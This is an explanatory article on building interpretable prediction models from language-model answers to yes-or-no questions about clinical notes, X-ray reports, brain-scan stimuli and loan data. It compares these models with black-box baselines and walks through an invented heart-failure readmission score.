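For two of the tasks below, they asked about ten common diagnoses and added two questions of their own, on whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. For the third task, which was to sort chest X-ray reports by their findings, a radiologist wrote 105 questions. These are the AUROCs:

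| Method | Readmission within 30 days | Death in hospital | X-ray findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 asked for the outcome directly | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression on yes-or-no answers | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| Logistic regression on probabilities | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| Logistic regression on 100 words | 0.613 | 0.787 | 0.881 |
| Logistic regression on 30,000 words | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
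| BERT trained on the task | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |

The questions outperform a list of 100 words, but a network trained on the same notes outperforms the questions by 0.035 to 0.102. The largest gap, on the X-ray reports, overstates the disadvantage of using questions, because a program produced the labels from the wording of the reports, and a model given every word can learn to imitate that program.

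Probabilities did much better than plain answers, but the reason isn't clear. McInerney and colleagues see them as a fair way to express the language model's uncertainty. The probabilities might also leak other information about the patient. A "maybe" on heart disease could reflect how ill the patient sounds in general, just as a "red wing" score could reveal the species. For predicting deaths from the ten diagnosis questions alone, plain answers had an AUROC of 0.699, about the same as the hospital's own diagnosis codes (0.697), while probabilities reached 0.752. The higher score doesn't prove leakage, because hospital codes contain errors.

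Adding the two custom questions raised the figure from 0.752 to 0.806. But asking whether a condition is life-threatening is close to asking for the outcome. McInerney and colleagues warn against questions like "Is the patient at risk of death?", which predict well but only move the unexplained judgment into the feature.

The named features helped people find faults. The model flagged one X-ray report for fluid in the lungs, although the official label was negative. A radiologist looked at the features behind the prediction, reread the report and concluded that the label was wrong. In another case, a sign of a collapsed lung counted as evidence against a less serious condition that a collapsed lung often causes. The radiologist suspected that this reflected a reporting habit, since doctors who find something critical may not record the minor finding beside it.

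### Choosing better questions

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, tested the method on brain scans of three people listening to more than 20 hours of stories. GPT-4 wrote 674 yes-or-no questions about short pieces of text, such as whether a sentence describes a physical action, and smaller language models answered them for every ten-word stretch of the stories. A linear model using the answers predicted brain activity 26% better than an older readable model with 985 features, and 5% better than features from BERT. The best features from LLaMA, a larger language model, predicted it about 7% better than the answers did. For one listener, 29 questions were enough to beat the 985 features.

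Answering hundreds of questions separately takes a lot of computation, so Benara and colleagues trained one small network to give all 674 answers at once. Its answers matched the original ones 88.5% of the time, yet predictions based on them hardly changed. Errors in single answers partly cancel when each prediction depends on many answers, so good predictions are weak evidence that the answers are right.

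GPT-4 wrote most of those questions in advance. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, let the data decide which questions survive. Their method, BC-LLM, keeps a handful of questions and repeatedly tries to replace one. It splits the training data at random, and the language model proposes a replacement after seeing which phrases predict the outcome in one part. The rest of the data then tests the proposal. In the simplest version, the chance of accepting the new question is

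min(L_new / L_old, 1),

where L is the probability that a model with that question gives to the outcomes in the part held back. A question that makes those outcomes more probable always gets in, and one that makes them half as probable gets in half the time. Feng and colleagues prove that with enough data the process settles on the best questions, even if the language model's suggestions are poor to begin with.

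Feng and colleagues tested BC-LLM on 37 families of birds, using four to ten questions per family and GPT-4o-mini to answer them. It identified 68.0% of the birds, compared with 65.8% for a model on human-labelled concepts and 66.4% for an ordinary image network. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The image network was also a weak baseline, because only its last layer was retrained, on small sets of photographs. GPT-4o-mini itself would be a fairer baseline, since it answered the readable model's questions about the photographs. BC-LLM also averages predictions from several sets of questions, so a reader has to follow several scoring sheets, as with an average of EBMs.

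The same method, BC-LLM, added four questions about clinical notes to a hospital's existing model of readmission for heart failure. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.64, but with 500 test patients, the uncertainty range around 0.64 is 0.58 to 0.70. Ratings from four clinicians are more encouraging. On a 1-to-3 relevance scale, they gave BC-LLM's questions an average of 2.5, and nothing else they rated averaged more than 2.1. One of the questions was whether follow-up appointments had been scheduled, which is something the hospital could change.

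Asking language models to compare cases may also be a better way to find features than asking them for a list. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), language models compare items in pairs and give reasons, and a statistical model combines the reasons into features. This method recovered the features significantly better than asking for them directly, even when the model asked was GPT-5.4 with high reasoning.

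### Why not ask the language model for the answer?

In several recent comparisons, a simple model that used answers to questions about the input outperformed a language model that gave its prediction directly. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) scores online comments on named concepts to recognise hate speech and replies to it. Language models that classified the comments directly did worst on most of the datasets, and worse than a random baseline on one.

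*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) fits logistic regression to ten yes-or-no features. On the FICO loan data, one of its tasks, a language model asked to classify applicants directly labeled 81% of them "at risk" when only half were, and its accuracy was close to chance. The ten-feature model did not have this bias. Finding the features took 5,010 language model calls for 500 training cases, but each new applicant needs only one call, the same as for a direct answer.

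These comparisons are uneven because the logistic regression was trained on hundreds of labelled outcomes, while the language model that answers directly was given none. The language model may interpret a missed payment correctly but have no information about how often this lender's customers default. The results are therefore a good reason to fit a small model to a language model's answers, but they don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. Measuring that loss requires a competing model trained on the same outcomes, and in the tests on notes and brain scans, such competitors mostly performed better.

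Stronger language models should help both approaches. In the hate-speech study, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 as the scorer improved the concept-based models as well.

### Do the answers match people's?

Language models can often supply meaningful features from medical text. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 1,664 questions about patients, which a breast-cancer specialist had also answered from the records. The model was right 95.3% of the time. In 38 cases, though, rewording the question without altering its meaning changed whether the model answered correctly.

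Language models' accuracy varies a lot with the question. Benara and colleagues tested several models on 54 sets of yes-or-no labels and found fairly high accuracy on average. But on "Is the input about math research?" accuracy was close to chance, because the models answered yes for chemistry papers containing formulas.

Sometimes the records don't contain the answer. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) covers the transfer of patient records into a clinical registry. In its pilot, a language model could answer laboratory questions from 79% of the documents that might have contained the answer, but questions about the hospital stay from only 40%. A yes-or-no form can't show that an answer is missing unless it includes a "not stated" option.

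### One note, six answers, one score

The six questions in this invented case are modelled on the ones BC-LLM found for heart-failure patients. The constant is −2.2, and each "yes" adds that question's points.

| Question | What the note says | Model's answer | Points for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent hospital admissions? | Third admission this year | Yes | +0.9 |
| Heart failure with reduced ejection fraction? | Ejection fraction 30% | Yes | +0.7 |
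| Uncontrolled diabetes? | HbA1c 9.8% | Yes | +0.5 |
| Multiple medications? | Goes home on eleven medicines | Yes | +0.4 |
| Substance dependence? | No alcohol or drugs | No | +0.8 |
| Follow-up appointment scheduled? | Patient will ring the clinic | Yes | −0.6 |

The total is −2.2 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.3, which gives a readmission risk of 43%. But the last answer is wrong, because nobody has made an appointment. A nurse who compares the form with the note can correct it to "no". The total then rises to +0.3 and the risk to 57%, which could decide whether the hospital phones the patient next week.

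| Step | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing the six questions | In part. Anyone can read the list and test another question, but not see why the language model proposed these |
| Turning the note into an answer | No. This happens inside the language model |
| The answer itself | Yes, against the note, one question at a time |
| A probability used instead of an answer | No |
| The points and the sum | Yes, with a pencil |

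The row about probabilities matters because a probability is harder to check than a yes-or-no answer. If the language model had given the appointment a probability of 0.6 instead of answering "yes", the risk would be 48.5%. The nurse can see that no appointment exists, but she couldn't tell from the note whether 0.6 should have been 0.5.

Some systems use a language model to extract meaningful features, then feed them to a black-box model. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes one for children with suspected appendicitis. A language model fills in a form from a clinician's free text, a program discards impossible values, and boosted trees compute the risk. People can inspect the form, but the language model and the boosted trees are both black boxes.

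### A doctor with the same form

People regard a stroke score as interpretable even though a doctor has to judge whether the patient has heart failure. The doctor can point to the line in the note that she relied on, but she can't report how she understood it. A language model filling in the same form can also quote a line. In either case, the quotation may not be the real cause of the answer, but a colleague can check whether it supports the answer. Someone checking an item on the form is therefore in much the same position whether a doctor or a model filled it in.

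A doctor who ticks "yes" passes on one bit, whereas a language model that reports 0.6 may pass on a general impression of the patient in a feature labelled as an appointment. Rounding the model's answer to yes or no removes this difference but lowers accuracy, as McInerney and colleagues measured.

Doctors and language models also make mistakes in different patterns. Doctors vary in how they misread notes, so some of their errors cancel out. If a hospital uses one language model, the same misreading can affect every patient whose note contains the same phrase, and a small change to the question can cause it. But before using the model, the hospital can run it on thousands of old notes, measure the error on each question, reword the questions with high error, and run it again, which is more repetition than a group of doctors would accept.

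The comparison favors the language model in one respect, because the text it processes already contains people's observations. For a note to say "ejection fraction 30%", somebody must have scanned the heart and measured it. McInerney and colleagues' X-ray models used only what radiologists had written about the X-rays, not the images themselves. With a photograph or a scan, the model also has to identify the features in the image, and people rejected most of CLIP's matches.
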